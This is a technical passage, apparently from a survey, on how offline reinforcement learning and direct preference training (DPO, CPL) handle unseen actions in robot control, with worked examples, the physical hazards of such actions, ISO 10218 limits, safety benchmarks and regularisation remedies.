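A controller trained with a direct preference loss takes a maximum over actions if it always executes the most probable one. It makes that choice only when the robot runs, and the choice never becomes a training target for another state. Repeated training rounds come closer to bootstrapping, because the shifted policy from one round can serve as the reference for the next. But each round usually adds new judgments, which may cover actions the policy has just started to produce.

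Neither offline reinforcement learning nor training with direct preference losses uses states outside its dataset. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020) note in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that the Bellman backup evaluates unseen actions only in recorded states, though the trained policy may still reach unseen states when it runs. A robot arm trained on preferences can also reach an unseen state, for example after spilling its cup.

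### How much must the data cover?

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, borrow the idea of coverage from offline reinforcement learning to compare DPO with methods that train a separate reward model. They assume that both actions in each pair come from the reference policy, so an action that this policy never produces is also absent from the pairs. Global coverage means that some constant $C$ satisfies

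$$\max_{s,a}\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} \le C \quad\text{for every policy } \pi.$$

One possible policy always performs the rarest action, so the reference policy must give every action a probability of at least $1/C$. Local coverage requires the same bound only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

They prove that DPO needs global coverage. Without it, a policy can have almost exactly the right implicit rewards on the data and still score minus infinity on the KL-penalised objective. In the cup example, suppose the reference policy performs only the two lifts, and the implicit reward of each is 0.01 too low. With $\beta = 0.1$, both lifts then have $e^{-0.1} \approx 90.5\%$ of their optimal probability, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the sweep. The reference policy gives the sweep zero probability, so the KL divergence is infinite and the objective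 is minus infinity. This doesn't imply that the sweep does any damage. The result is still stronger than the earlier counterexample separating DPO from PPO, which relied on unanimous votes.

Global coverage is also sufficient. If the implicit rewards have a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the data, DPO's shortfall from the optimum is at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. This guarantee is of little use for a robot. With $10^{135}$ possible chunks, the rarest has a probability of at most $10^{-135}$, so $C$ is at least $10^{135}$. With continuous actions, no finite $C$ exists, because a policy can concentrate its density in an arbitrarily small region.

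Online methods need only local coverage if the learned reward $r$ stays between $-R$ and $R$, because this limits how far the optimal policy can diverge from the reference policy. The KL divergence between them is the optimal policy's average of $r/\beta$ minus $\log Z$, and $\log Z$ is at least the reference policy's average of $r/\beta$. The divergence is therefore at most the difference between the two averages, which can't exceed $2R/\beta$. Engineers routinely clip or normalise a reward model's output, but DPO's implicit reward is a log-ratio that can grow indefinitely, so DPO has no such limit.

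The limit can still be loose. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, it allows a divergence of 20, and an error in the reward model can raise an action's probability from one in a billion to about a third. Song and colleagues warn of this exponential amplification and suspect that online methods would fail if the data covered only the best policy. Earlier theory shows that an explicitly pessimistic algorithm can handle such data, but it needs too much computation to run at scale.

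"Online" here means that the policy generates actions during training, so that the KL penalty applies to them. These actions need no labels. Song and colleagues' hybrid method, HyPO, does this by adding a KL penalty on the model's own samples to the DPO loss. On Reddit summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44% to 51%. A robot policy could sample actions for such a penalty in recorded states without the arm performing them.

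Coverage doesn't always require every action to appear in the data. If reward depends on a few features that actions share, pairs that vary along all of those features can determine the reward of an unseen action. Song and colleagues claim that DPO can then raise the probability of an unseen best response while lowering the probability of every response in the data. The reward weights in their proof's example mistakenly make the unseen response the worst of the three, but swapping the two weights fixes this. In their simulation with 100 responses and 16 shared features, the pairs came from only 50 of the responses. DPO raised the probability of the best response, which was not among those 50, while the probability of the preferred responses fell.

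In another simulation, 500 responses shared no features and the preference pairs covered half of them. The average probability of the uncovered half rose, which Song and colleagues present as the harmful kind of extrapolation. This is puzzling because, if each response has its own score and the policy starts uniform, plain gradient descent should only lower that probability. The cause is probably their optimiser or how they represented the policy.

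### Remedies and their counterparts

*Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasan and Knottenbelt, 2025) sorts the remedies for extrapolation error into three groups. Some methods make value estimates pessimistic, some keep the policy near the data, and others learn only the value of the policy that produced the data.

Fujimoto and colleagues, who diagnosed the problem, also proposed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which keeps the policy near the data. A generative model trained on the data produces several candidate actions, another network adjusts each one within a fixed range, and BCQ takes the one the critic scores highest. BCQ is imitation when there is one candidate and no adjustment, and it approaches ordinary Q-learning with many candidates and a wide range. It matched or beat the policy that generated the data on every task, and it clearly outperformed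 a demonstrator that acted at random 30% of the time. For a simplified version of BCQ in a deterministic environment with finitely many states, Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the learned policy does at least as well as the policy that generated the data, starting from any recorded state.

*Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* (Xu, Suresh and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to preferences. The method fits a reward model to the comparisons and clones the behaviour in the data. Reinforcement learning can then change each number in the cloned policy's command by at most a fixed amount. Training with a direct preference loss doesn't involve choosing actions, so such a limit would have to apply when the robot runs.

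Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is the best-known pessimistic method. In one common form, it adds a penalty to the usual error:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)]\Big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big].$$

The penalty pushes each action's value down in proportion to $e^{Q}$ and pushes the values of recorded actions back up. If a recorded action has a value of 1 and an unseen one has a value of 10, over 99.9% of the downward push falls on the unseen action. Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $\alpha$, a closely related penalty keeps the policy's estimated value at or below its true value. For simplicity, their derivation assumes that every action occurs at least once in each recorded state, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to unseen actions. In their experiments, CQL often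 achieved two to five times the return of earlier methods.

This penalty has an exact counterpart in preference training. For a recorded action,

$$\log\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')} - Q(s,a) = -\log\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}},$$

which is the behaviour-cloning loss of a policy that chooses actions in proportion to $e^{Q}$. CQL is therefore Q-learning with an imitation term, and the nearest equivalent for DPO is to imitate the preferred actions as well as compare them. That addition prevented the collapse in the *FlowPRO* ablation, although the identity doesn't strictly apply to a flow policy's prediction errors. Other researchers have built pessimism into the preference loss itself.

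Implicit Q-learning (IQL), from Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoids asking for the value of an unseen action at all. It replaces the maximum in the target with a learned state value $V(s')$ and fits that value to recorded actions with a lopsided squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}(Q(s,a) < V(s))\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big].$$

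With $\tau = 0.5$, $V$ is the average value of the recorded actions. A larger $\tau$ penalises underestimates more than overestimates, which moves $V$ towards the value of the best recorded action. If the log contains two equally frequent actions worth 0 and 1, $V = \tau$ minimises the loss, so $\tau = 0.9$ gives 0.9. An unseen action that the network values at 10 does not affect $V$.

IQL then trains the policy by weighted imitation, minimising $-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[e^{\eta(Q-V)}\log\pi(a \mid s)\big]$, where $\eta$ sets how strongly the loss favours better actions. All the weights are positive, so moving probability from recorded actions to an unseen one always raises the loss. If two equally frequent lifts have weights of 3 and 1, the optimal probabilities are $(0.75, 0.25, 0)$, where the last is for the sweep. DPO never evaluates an unseen action either, but its loss does not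 necessarily rise when probability moves onto one. The equivalent of IQL in preference training is to imitate only the preferred actions, perhaps with weights. Even that can produce an unseen action, as in the earlier example of two routes around a bottle.

### Where offline reinforcement learning fails now

Recent work attributes less of the problem to the learned values themselves. Park and colleagues found in 2024 that policy extraction, the step that turns those values into a policy, is a major bottleneck. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on this finding and argues that training the actor on the critic's scores amplifies the critic's errors and forces a trade-off between high value and closeness to the data. It proposes training the actor only to imitate the logged data, then using the critic to choose among the actor's suggestions when the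 policy runs, much as BCQ does. This limits performance because the actor won't suggest good behaviour that is missing from the data or extremely rare in it.

Too much pessimism is another current concern. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) try to correct the excessively low value estimates of earlier conservative methods. They build targets from several consecutive recorded steps instead of one, which draws the estimates closer to the value of the policy that generated the data. They report consistent gains over single-step methods on a standard benchmark. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) claims in its subtitle that the structure of pessimism matters more than the amount.

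These concerns are more relevant to preference training than the original diagnosis was. Even an accurate critic doesn't determine how the policy should change, and training with a direct preference loss has to determine this from preference pairs alone.

### Does removing the value function remove the problem?

Direct preference training doesn't learn a value function, so it doesn't bootstrap, and one bad estimate can't contaminate the targets of earlier states. Unseen actions are still a problem, because the policy implies a reward for the sweep even though nobody judged the sweep, and the arm acts on that reward.

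Whether a method learns a value function is a poor guide to its safety. In the experiments, the flow policy that collapsed under plain DPO had no value function, while IQL has one but never trains it on unseen actions. It matters more whether any part of the training stops the policy from putting probability on actions missing from the data.

Giving up value learning also has a drawback. Kostrikov and colleagues found that methods without repeated backups do very poorly on simulated mazes where the robot must combine parts of several mediocre attempts into one good route. CPL relies on human preferences, rather than backups, to reflect where each movement leads. If they don't, the policy has no other source for that information.

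Some methods combine the two approaches. *Preferred-Action-Optimized Diffusion Policies for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Guan et al., 2024) uses a critic to rank pairs of actions and trains a diffusion policy on the rankings with a DPO-style loss. The critic is unreliable far from the data, so the method draws new candidate actions from a clone of the behaviour policy. It also adds an imitation term and allows for a small share of wrong labels. Turning values into rankings limits the damage from any one error, because an overestimate of any size can at most reverse a label.

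Srinivasan and Knottenbelt observe that methods trained on recorded pairs can't evaluate actions outside the data. Their own method draws both actions in each pair from the current policy, so an unseen action enters the loss as soon as the policy produces it. Two learned models then score the action, one for its value and one for its resemblance to the recorded data. If the second model gives the unseen action a low score, training pushes the policy away from it. Otherwise, the result depends on a value estimate with no data behind it, which is the same extrapolation error that occurs in offline reinforcement learning.

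## Why can an unseen action be physically dangerous?

A robot executes an unseen action like any other command, because most of the software between the policy and the motors checks whether the arm can make a movement, not whether the movement makes sense for the task. Many unseen actions are harmless because the arm only passes through empty space. Others are dangerous because the arm can hit something, trap someone or drop its load before a safeguard intervenes or the policy uses a new camera image to correct the movement.

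### From command to contact

Suppose the cup arm receives a new command every 0.1 seconds. Training has moved its policy 4.4 cm further from the bottle, as in the earlier Gaussian example, and the arm tries to make the whole shift in one step. A person's hand is resting on the side away from the bottle.

| Stage | What happens | What can stop the action |
|---|---|---|
| Policy output | The network outputs a sideways displacement of 4.4 cm | A comparison with recorded actions, if engineers have added one |
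| Clipping | Software limits each number in the command to a fixed range | The range, if 4.4 cm lies outside it |
| Low-level controller | The command becomes joint angles and motor torques | Limits on joint angle, speed and torque |
| Motion | The gripper moves towards the hand | A collision check or proximity sensor, if it covers the hand |
| Contact | The gripper presses on the hand | Force sensing, but only after contact |
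| Next observation | The camera shows the result | The policy, if it can recover from this state |

Clipping is a weak filter because it treats each number in a command separately. Every number can be ordinary while the combination is unseen. The right range also depends on the state, which clipping ignores. A command to open the gripper is within range whether the cup is on the shelf or held in mid-air. In policies that output tokens, the bins cover only a fixed range, which imposes a similar limit with the same weakness.

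The low-level controller can make contact worse. Many controllers act like a spring, pushing harder the further the arm is from its target. If the hand blocks the gripper after 1 cm, the arm is still 3.4 cm short of its target. With a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, it presses on the hand with 68 newtons and keeps pressing until the target changes or a safeguard intervenes.

### Between two observations

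With action chunks, the step in the last row of the table may come late. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading imitation-trained policies execute as much as 0.5 to 1 second of movement before using a new observation. FlowPRO's policy predicts 50 commands, or one second of movement, at a time. *πR²* (2026) points out that a robot executing commands this way can't react to sensor input that arrives in the meantime.

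The model also needs time to compute. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) cites a delay of 321 milliseconds for a version of OpenVLA its developers had optimised for speed. Suppose a robot starts computing a new chunk every 0.5 seconds while it executes the old one, and each computation takes 0.3 seconds. If a hand appears just after the camera image for one chunk is taken, the policy's response reaches the motors 0.8 seconds later. An arm moving at 0.25 metres per second travels 0.2 metres in that time. Force sensing and speed limits can still act during the delay, because they don't depend on the policy.

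Switching between action chunks can produce an unseen action. Black and colleagues describe an old chunk that passes above an obstacle and a new one that passes below it. Jumping between them partway through requires a very high acceleration that is absent from the training data. Averaging the two reduces the acceleration but gives poor actions, much as a path between two demonstrated routes runs into the bottle.

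Their remedy, real-time chunking, keeps the commands that the robot will execute before the new chunk is ready, then generates the rest of the chunk to fit them. This makes movement smoother, but it also ties new actions to old ones. If the old chunk was moving the robot towards the hand, the new one starts with part of that movement. Zeng and colleagues object more generally that such methods reduce a robot's ability to react.

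Executing fewer actions from each chunk would limit the damage from a bad one, but it often lowers task success. Zeng and colleagues attribute this mainly to demonstrators relying on memory that the policy lacks. For example, an operator may pause before a lift, and a policy given only the last image or two can't infer how long the pause has lasted. When they gave policies a long enough history of observations, the ones that took a new observation after every action performed best. A policy with enough history can therefore perform well without long stretches between observations.

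### How one bad action leads to others

Once a sharp wrist turn has spilled the cup, the reference policy is unreliable too, because the demonstrations it learned from may not cover that state. Keeping the trained policy close to the reference, or switching back to the reference after an alarm, therefore offers little protection.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of these errors can grow with the square of a task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the result. Let a task last $T$ steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the learned policy $\pi$ chooses a different action from the expert $\pi^*$, averaged over the states that the expert visits. The total expected costs $J$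 then satisfy

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

Until its first mistake, the learner follows the expert's path, so the chance that it leaves the path at some step is at most $T\epsilon$. After the mistake, the training error gives no guarantee, and every remaining step may have the maximum cost, which adds at most $T$. Multiplying these two bounds gives the square in $T^2\epsilon$.

In a task of 300 steps with an error rate of 0.1%, mistakes would affect 0.3 steps on average if the robot recovered from each one immediately. If errors are independent and the first one ruins the rest of the attempt, the average loss is 41 steps. The bound on the extra cost is 90. With an error rate of 1%, the bound rises to 900, which is useless because the total cost can't exceed 300. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) includes this cap in its result for a deterministic expert.

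Ross and colleagues also give a better bound for tasks where mistakes are easy to repair. If one wrong action, followed by expert control, adds at most $u$ to the remaining cost, then the extra cost is at most $uT\epsilon$, or 1.5 in the same example with $u = 5$. But $\epsilon$ here is the error rate in the states that the learned policy itself reaches, and ordinary imitation doesn't control that rate. The value of $u$ is small for a sideways shift through empty space but large for a spilled cup, because even the expert can't put the water back.

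These bounds don't transfer directly to preference training. A low imitation loss is evidence that $\epsilon$ is small, but a low DPO loss is not, since the policy can reach it while making the demonstrated actions improbable. However, $\epsilon$ counts every departure from the expert, including improvements, so a policy could differ from its demonstrators at every step and still do the task better.

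When actions are continuous, a learned command almost never matches the expert's exactly, so $\epsilon$ would be close to 1 even for an excellent policy. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) studied small numerical errors instead. They prove that for some systems, the error during execution grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the system would damp out any disturbance on its own. For example, an error of 1 mm that grows by 10% per step reaches about 12 cm after 50 steps.

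The error grows through the policy's own corrections. In the proof, the demonstrations fit two possible systems, and the correction that stabilises one destabilises the other. This worst-case result covers smooth policies that are deterministic or add the same noise in every state. In a simulation of such a system, a diffusion policy accumulated less error than ordinary behaviour cloning, and executing four or eight actions at a time reduced the error further. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that simple imitation avoids the problem if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also recommends executing actions in chunks and collecting more exploratory data.

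With chunking, the policy makes fewer corrections, so a small error has fewer chances to grow, but a large error runs for longer before the policy can respond. The evidence that chunking limits the growth of small errors is mixed. Zeng and colleagues found that compounding error influenced the best execution length much less than the demonstrators' use of memory did.

### How often would it happen?

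Even a rare unseen action becomes likely over enough decisions. If each decision independently has probability $p$ of producing a far-off action, the chance of at least one in $n$ decisions is $1-(1-p)^n$. A policy that makes a decision every half second makes 57,600 of them in an eight-hour shift.

| Chance per decision | At least one in 300 decisions | At least one in a shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Almost certain |
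| 0.1% | 26% | Almost certain |
| One in a million | 0.03% | 5.6% |

To keep the risk below 1% per shift, the chance per decision must be below about one in 5.7 million. Such a low rate is very hard to establish by testing, because an engineer would need about 17 million decisions without a single far-off action to be 95% confident of it. That takes 100 days of continuous operation.

Far-off actions may not occur independently, because they may depend on details of the scene, such as the lighting or a particular cup. Suppose one attempt in a hundred takes place in a scene that triggers a far-off action at every decision, and the other attempts contain none. The average rate is still 1% per decision, but only 1% of attempts contain a far-off action, compared with 95% under independence. The robot would then pass most tests but fail repeatedly in a kitchen with the triggering lighting or cup.

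The calculation also counts all far-off actions, and only some of them cause damage. If one in a hundred does, a 1% rate of far-off actions gives a 3% chance of damage over 300 independent decisions. The share that causes damage depends on what is near the arm, what it is holding and which safeguards are active.

### Speed, force and stopping distance

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in February 2025. According to *The new standards for industrial robots*, an IBF Solutions article by a member of the ISO robotics committee, the European versions became harmonised standards under the EU's Machinery Directive in September 2026. A manufacturer that follows them can presume that its machine meets the directive's safety requirements.

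Part 2 of the standard requires a reduced-speed function with a ceiling of 250 millimetres per second. A shift of 4.4 cm in 0.1 seconds has an average speed of 440 millimetres per second, 1.76 times that ceiling. If the arm starts and ends at rest, its peak speed is higher, reaching 880 millimetres per second if it accelerates steadily for half the time and brakes steadily for the other half. The gripper in FlowPRO's tasks typically moves between a few millimetres and a centimetre in 0.7 seconds, so the shift is about 30 times as fast as the upper end of that range.

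With the ceiling active, the arm covers 2.5 cm in the first 0.1 seconds. If the command specifies a target position and the controller keeps moving the arm toward it, the arm covers the other 1.9 cm in the next 0.08 seconds, and the gripper still hits the hand, though more gently.

Contact force depends on speed, on the moving mass $m$ and on the stiffness $k$ of whatever the arm hits. If the contact behaves like a spring and absorbs all the energy of the movement, the peak force is

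$$F = v\sqrt{mk}.$$

For a moving mass of 3 kg and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, the peak force is about 209 newtons at 0.44 metres per second and 119 newtons at 0.25 metres per second. These values are illustrative, and a motor that keeps pushing increases the force.

How much force is safe depends on the type of contact. IBF Solutions explains that the 2025 edition incorporates the contact limits for collaborative robots, which work near people without a fence, from an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066. The limits differ for clamped contact, where a hand can't get away, and transient contact, where the robot only pushes it aside. Pressure limits matter most for sharp edges and force limits for broad surfaces. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a set of safety tests for VLA models, cites ISO/TS 15066 as setting transient limits twice as high as clamped limits.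 A force that is acceptable as a brief push can therefore be too high if the hand is trapped against a table.

Joint limits offer little protection against a sideways gripper shift of 4.4 cm. At a joint 60 cm from the gripper, that shift takes about 4° of rotation, which is well within the range of most arms unless the joint is already near its limit.

Stopping distance varies with the arm, its load and its speed. If a safeguard needs 0.1 seconds to react and the brakes then slow the arm by 5 metres per second squared, an arm moving at 0.44 metres per second travels another 6.3 cm. At 0.25 metres per second, it travels 3.1 cm. At the higher speed, the arm covers the full 4.4 cm before the brakes take effect, even if the safeguard is triggered as the shift begins. Protection therefore has to come from keeping enough distance in advance, or from limiting speed and force so that contact is tolerable.

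The 2025 edition also introduces a class for robots so weak that they pose no significant hazard. ANSI's summary, *ISO 10218-1:2025*, lists a new test of maximum force for this class. An unseen movement by such a robot is unlikely to injure anyone by force alone. But ISO 10218 covers industrial workplaces and excludes situations where the public has access (ISO, 2025), so a household robot needs other rules.

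### What safeguards catch and what they miss

Runtime safeguards work well against movements that are fast, forceful or headed for a known obstacle. A speed limit slows the sharp wrist turn, a collision check can reject a path through the bottle, and force sensing can stop an arm that presses on a hand. The 2025 standard requires both emergency and protective stops. People can also interrupt a failing attempt, as FlowPRO's operators did, if the error develops slowly enough for them to notice.

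None of these safeguards takes the task into account. If the gripper opens while holding the cup a metre above the floor, the arm breaks no speed or force limit, because it is neither moving fast nor pressing on anything. The cup hits the floor 0.45 seconds later at 4.4 metres per second, before a half-second action chunk would end.

Slow movements can also be dangerous. An arm that gently sets a full cup on a live power strip may satisfy every limit on speed, force and joint angle. *HazardArena* (2026) tests this kind of failure with pairs of scenes that require the same action but differ in whether it is safe. Across four VLA models, fine-tuning on safe examples alone improved success in the safe scenes but also made hazardous actions more common in the unsafe ones. Experiments on physical robots showed the same failure. The movements may be close to those in the training data, but the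 actions are unseen in a more important sense, because the data never paired those movements with that context.

Stopping can also be the wrong response. If the arm stops with the cup tilted, the water keeps pouring out. According to IBF Solutions, the revised standard calls for a normal stop that doesn't release the load unintentionally. But the standard can't specify a safe resting state for every object a household robot might carry.

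### Tests of unsafe actions

Fan and colleagues checked existing simulated tasks for excessive contact force, dropped or tilted objects, disturbed surroundings and other hazards. Fifteen tabletop policies completed more than 90% of their tasks, yet each broke at least one safety rule in 18% to 28% of its episodes. In a set of kitchen tasks, each policy broke a rule in 38% to 56% of its successful episodes. In a small trial on a real arm, four of the 26 successful episodes were unsafe.

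Some of these violations are minor, since moving a nearby object by more than 5 mm counts as one. In one kitchen task, every successful attempt by every policy broke a rule, which suggests that the task or the rule is flawed. The 200-newton ceiling on contact force is a stand-in used in simulation, not an ISO limit for the human body. Simulated forces are also imprecise because the simulator smooths out brief impacts.

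When contact force exceeded its ceiling, the longest excess typically lasted one control step in the tabletop tasks and four in the kitchen tasks, or at most 200 milliseconds. There was little gradual build-up beforehand. A policy that takes a new observation every half second may record only the aftermath, so a safeguard against impacts has to act within the chunk. Tilted objects typically stayed tilted for 24 to 57 steps, which gives a monitor more time to respond.

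Other benchmarks cover different hazards. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) tested ten models in randomly generated scenes and found that more varied training led to safer trajectories, but the models still often failed the task. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) defines 13 safety categories, some of which concern instructions and perception rather than the arm's movement.

None of these tests traced an injury to an unseen action or to training with a direct preference loss. The scenes in *SafeVLA-Bench* contain no people, so it could not have recorded an injury. Benchmarks also can't replace accident records or establish whether such an injury has ever occurred. Fan and colleagues did not measure how far the unsafe actions were from the training data. Sixteen of their 18 tabletop policies learned by imitation alone, so unsafe movement doesn't require preference training.

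In one case, preference training made a policy safer. Fan and colleagues collected 1,600 attempts from a flow-matching policy and built 607 pairs of successful attempts that started in the same state. Only the preferred attempt in each pair was safe. After training with a flow-matching form of DPO, the share of safe episodes rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three runs, while task success fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. They used the same safety rules to label the training pairs and to score the trained policy, so any new hazards that those rules don't measure would have gone undetected.

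## Which changes to training limit the problem, and what do they cost?

Under plain DPO, a Gaussian policy can keep lowering its loss by moving further past the preferred action. The remedies differ in where they stop this movement and how much useful learning they stop with it. In a small test for comparing them, the policy chooses the arm's sideways distance from the bottle, and its Gaussian has a fixed width $h$ of 1 cm. The preferred path is $g = 0.5$ cm further out than the rejected one, the reference mean lies midway between them, and the judge always picks the outer path. The overshoot is how far the trained mean passes the preferred path.

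### Giving the rejected clip less weight

Hejna and colleagues adapted a remedy from An and colleagues. They multiply the rejected clip's score by a constant $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPL}(\lambda)} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\Big(\alpha\sum_{\tau^+}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \lambda\,\alpha\sum_{\tau^-}\gamma^t\log\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big)\right].$$

If both sums fall by $\delta$, the ordinary CPL loss stays the same, but this one rises because the argument of $\sigma$ drops by $\alpha(1-\lambda)\delta$. In the earlier example with equal votes for two lifts, the two policies had the same ordinary CPL loss. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss is 0.88 for the policy that splits its probability between the lifts and 1.43 for the one that sweeps four times out of five.

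In the Gaussian test, the best mean maximises $-(\mu-a^+)^2 + \lambda(\mu-a^-)^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\mu = a^+ + \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,g.$$

The overshoot is therefore finite. It equals the gap at $\lambda = 0.5$, three times the gap at 0.75 and nine times the gap at 0.9, whatever the values of $h$ and $\alpha$. In the test, the mean stops 0.5 cm beyond the preferred path. But at $\lambda = 0.5$, a policy taught to prefer a level lift to one with 20° of tilt would tilt the cup 20° the other way. Very different pairs move the mean furthest here, whereas near-identical pairs did so under plain DPO with mixed votes.

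This calculation applies quite directly to the experiments, because Hejna and colleagues used a Gaussian policy with fixed variance on their main benchmark, MetaWorld, and set $\lambda = 0.5$. They computed $\log\pi(a \mid s)$ as minus the squared distance between the network's output and the recorded action. However, the formula assumes that both actions come from the same state, and CPL's clips usually pass through different states. In a state that only a rejected clip visits, nothing pulls the mean towards a preferred action, and the loss keeps falling as the mean moves away from the recorded one. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 halves the push away from the recorded action but does not bound it.

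Clips that appear in several comparisons are better protected. Early in training, when comparisons have similar weights, the pull towards a clip's actions is stronger than the push away from them if the clip wins more than $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ of its comparisons, which is a third when $\lambda = 0.5$.

The MetaWorld experiments used six simulated tasks, such as opening a drawer and picking an object from a bin. For each task, Hejna and colleagues trained a mediocre policy, recorded 2,500 episodes with added noise, and cut 64-step clips from them. They aimed for recordings that succeeded about half the time, but the actual rates ranged from 16% for pressing a button to 60% for opening a drawer. They built a sparse dataset, with each of 20,000 clips in one comparison, and a dense one that compared every pair among 2,500 clips.

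With sparse comparisons, CPL had a higher success rate than the main baseline, P-IQL, on five of the six tasks. P-IQL learns a reward model and then applies implicit Q-learning. CPL did even better with dense comparisons, even though they covered fewer states and actions. When the policies saw images instead of exact positions, CPL beat P-IQL on four tasks and tied on one with dense data, and the two performed about equally with sparse data. CPL trained 1.6 times as fast as P-IQL and had less than a quarter as many parameters.

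Hejna and colleagues attribute the advantage of dense data to more informative contrasts between clips. The one-third rule may also help explain it. Half the clips in the sparse set never win a comparison, while in a full ranking about two thirds win often enough that training, on balance, pulls the policy toward them.

The ablations provide little evidence about the effect of $\lambda$ itself. On the drawer task, CPL worked reasonably well at every value tried, and more tuning of $\lambda$ would have improved it. Pretraining with behaviour cloning helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The reported success rates are peaks of learning curves, averaged over eight neighbouring checkpoints and several training runs. Hejna and colleagues chose this measure because supervised methods overfit easily, but it does not capture any drift after the peak.

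This protection has two gaps. First, with unanimous votes and separate probabilities for each action, the loss can still approach zero while the policy moves nearly all its probability to the unseen action. For example, a policy with probabilities $(0.01, 10^{-8}, 0.99)$ for the preferred, rejected and unseen actions has a loss of about 0.01 at $\alpha = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$. Second, if a Gaussian policy also learns its width, as in CPL's tests on simulated walking and hopping, the best mean in the one-pair test is the same at every width, but the loss keeps falling as the width shrinks, so the policy can concentrate ever more tightly on the overshot action.

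### Imitating the preferred action as well

An imitation term penalises the policy directly for losing the preferred action. In the Gaussian test, adding

$$c\,\frac{(\mu-a^+)^2}{2h^2}$$

to the DPO loss gives a stationary point where the two forces balance:

$$\mu - a^+ = \frac{\beta g}{c}\,\sigma\big(\hat r(a^-)-\hat r(a^+)\big) \le \frac{\beta g}{c}.$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 1$, the overshoot is about 0.02 cm and can't exceed 0.05 cm. With the coefficients in *FlowPRO*, which defines errors and weights slightly differently, the limit is 0.58 times the gap. The term also works in the discrete example, where at $c = 1$ it adds 0.01 to the loss of a policy that lifts the cup level 99% of the time and 4.6 to the loss of one that does so 1% of the time.

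The drawback of an imitation term is that it trains the policy to copy the preferred action, though a judge may have picked that action only as the better of two poor attempts. A strong term keeps the policy near that attempt and can outweigh most of what the policy learns from the comparison. Hejna and colleagues also tried a version of CPL that imitates the whole dataset, including rejected clips, and found that down-weighting by $\lambda$ performed best.

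In the Gaussian test, a policy mean near $a^+$ can't be very far from $a^-$ when the two actions are close. A flow-matching policy is less constrained because it predicts a separate velocity for each noisy version of an action. It can therefore fit the preferred action well while its error on the rejected one grows. This is consistent with the *FlowPRO* ablation, where the rejected action's implicit reward diverged even with imitation.

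*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) examines DPO with an added term that imitates the reference policy's outputs. Earlier proofs that this combination avoids overoptimisation assumed that the set of possible policies has a form of convexity that language models lack. The paper shows that the guarantee fails without that assumption. This result is consistent with the one-pair calculation, which concerns one simple policy rather than every class of policies.

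### Holding implicit rewards near a common level

Guo and colleagues restore the part of the KL penalty that the DPO loss omits. Their complete regulariser compares the implicit rewards of all pairs of actions, which is impossible to compute for a large action set. Drawing extra samples would be slow and would again leave most actions out. Their method, Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO), instead combines all unlabelled actions into one "hyper response" $\mathcal{H}$, whose probability is whatever the labelled actions leave over:

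$$\pi(\mathcal{H} \mid s) = 1 - \pi(a^+ \mid s) - \pi(a^- \mid s).$$

The implicit reward of $\mathcal{H}$ is $\beta\log\big(\pi(\mathcal{H} \mid s)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(\mathcal{H} \mid s)\big)$. For a single pair, the loss is the DPO loss plus a penalty for each labelled action:

$$R(d) = -\tfrac12\log\sigma(d) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-d), \qquad d = \hat r(a) - \hat r(\mathcal{H}).$$

This penalty is smallest at $d = 0$ and grows in both directions. In the cup example with $\beta = 0.5$, the total loss is 2.08 for the reference policy and 4.35 for the policy that sweeps 99% of the time. The loss reaches its minimum, 1.73, when the policy's probabilities are about 0.92 for the level lift and 0.04 each for the tilted lift and the sweep. A finite solution exists even though the votes are unanimous, and the sweep becomes less likely.

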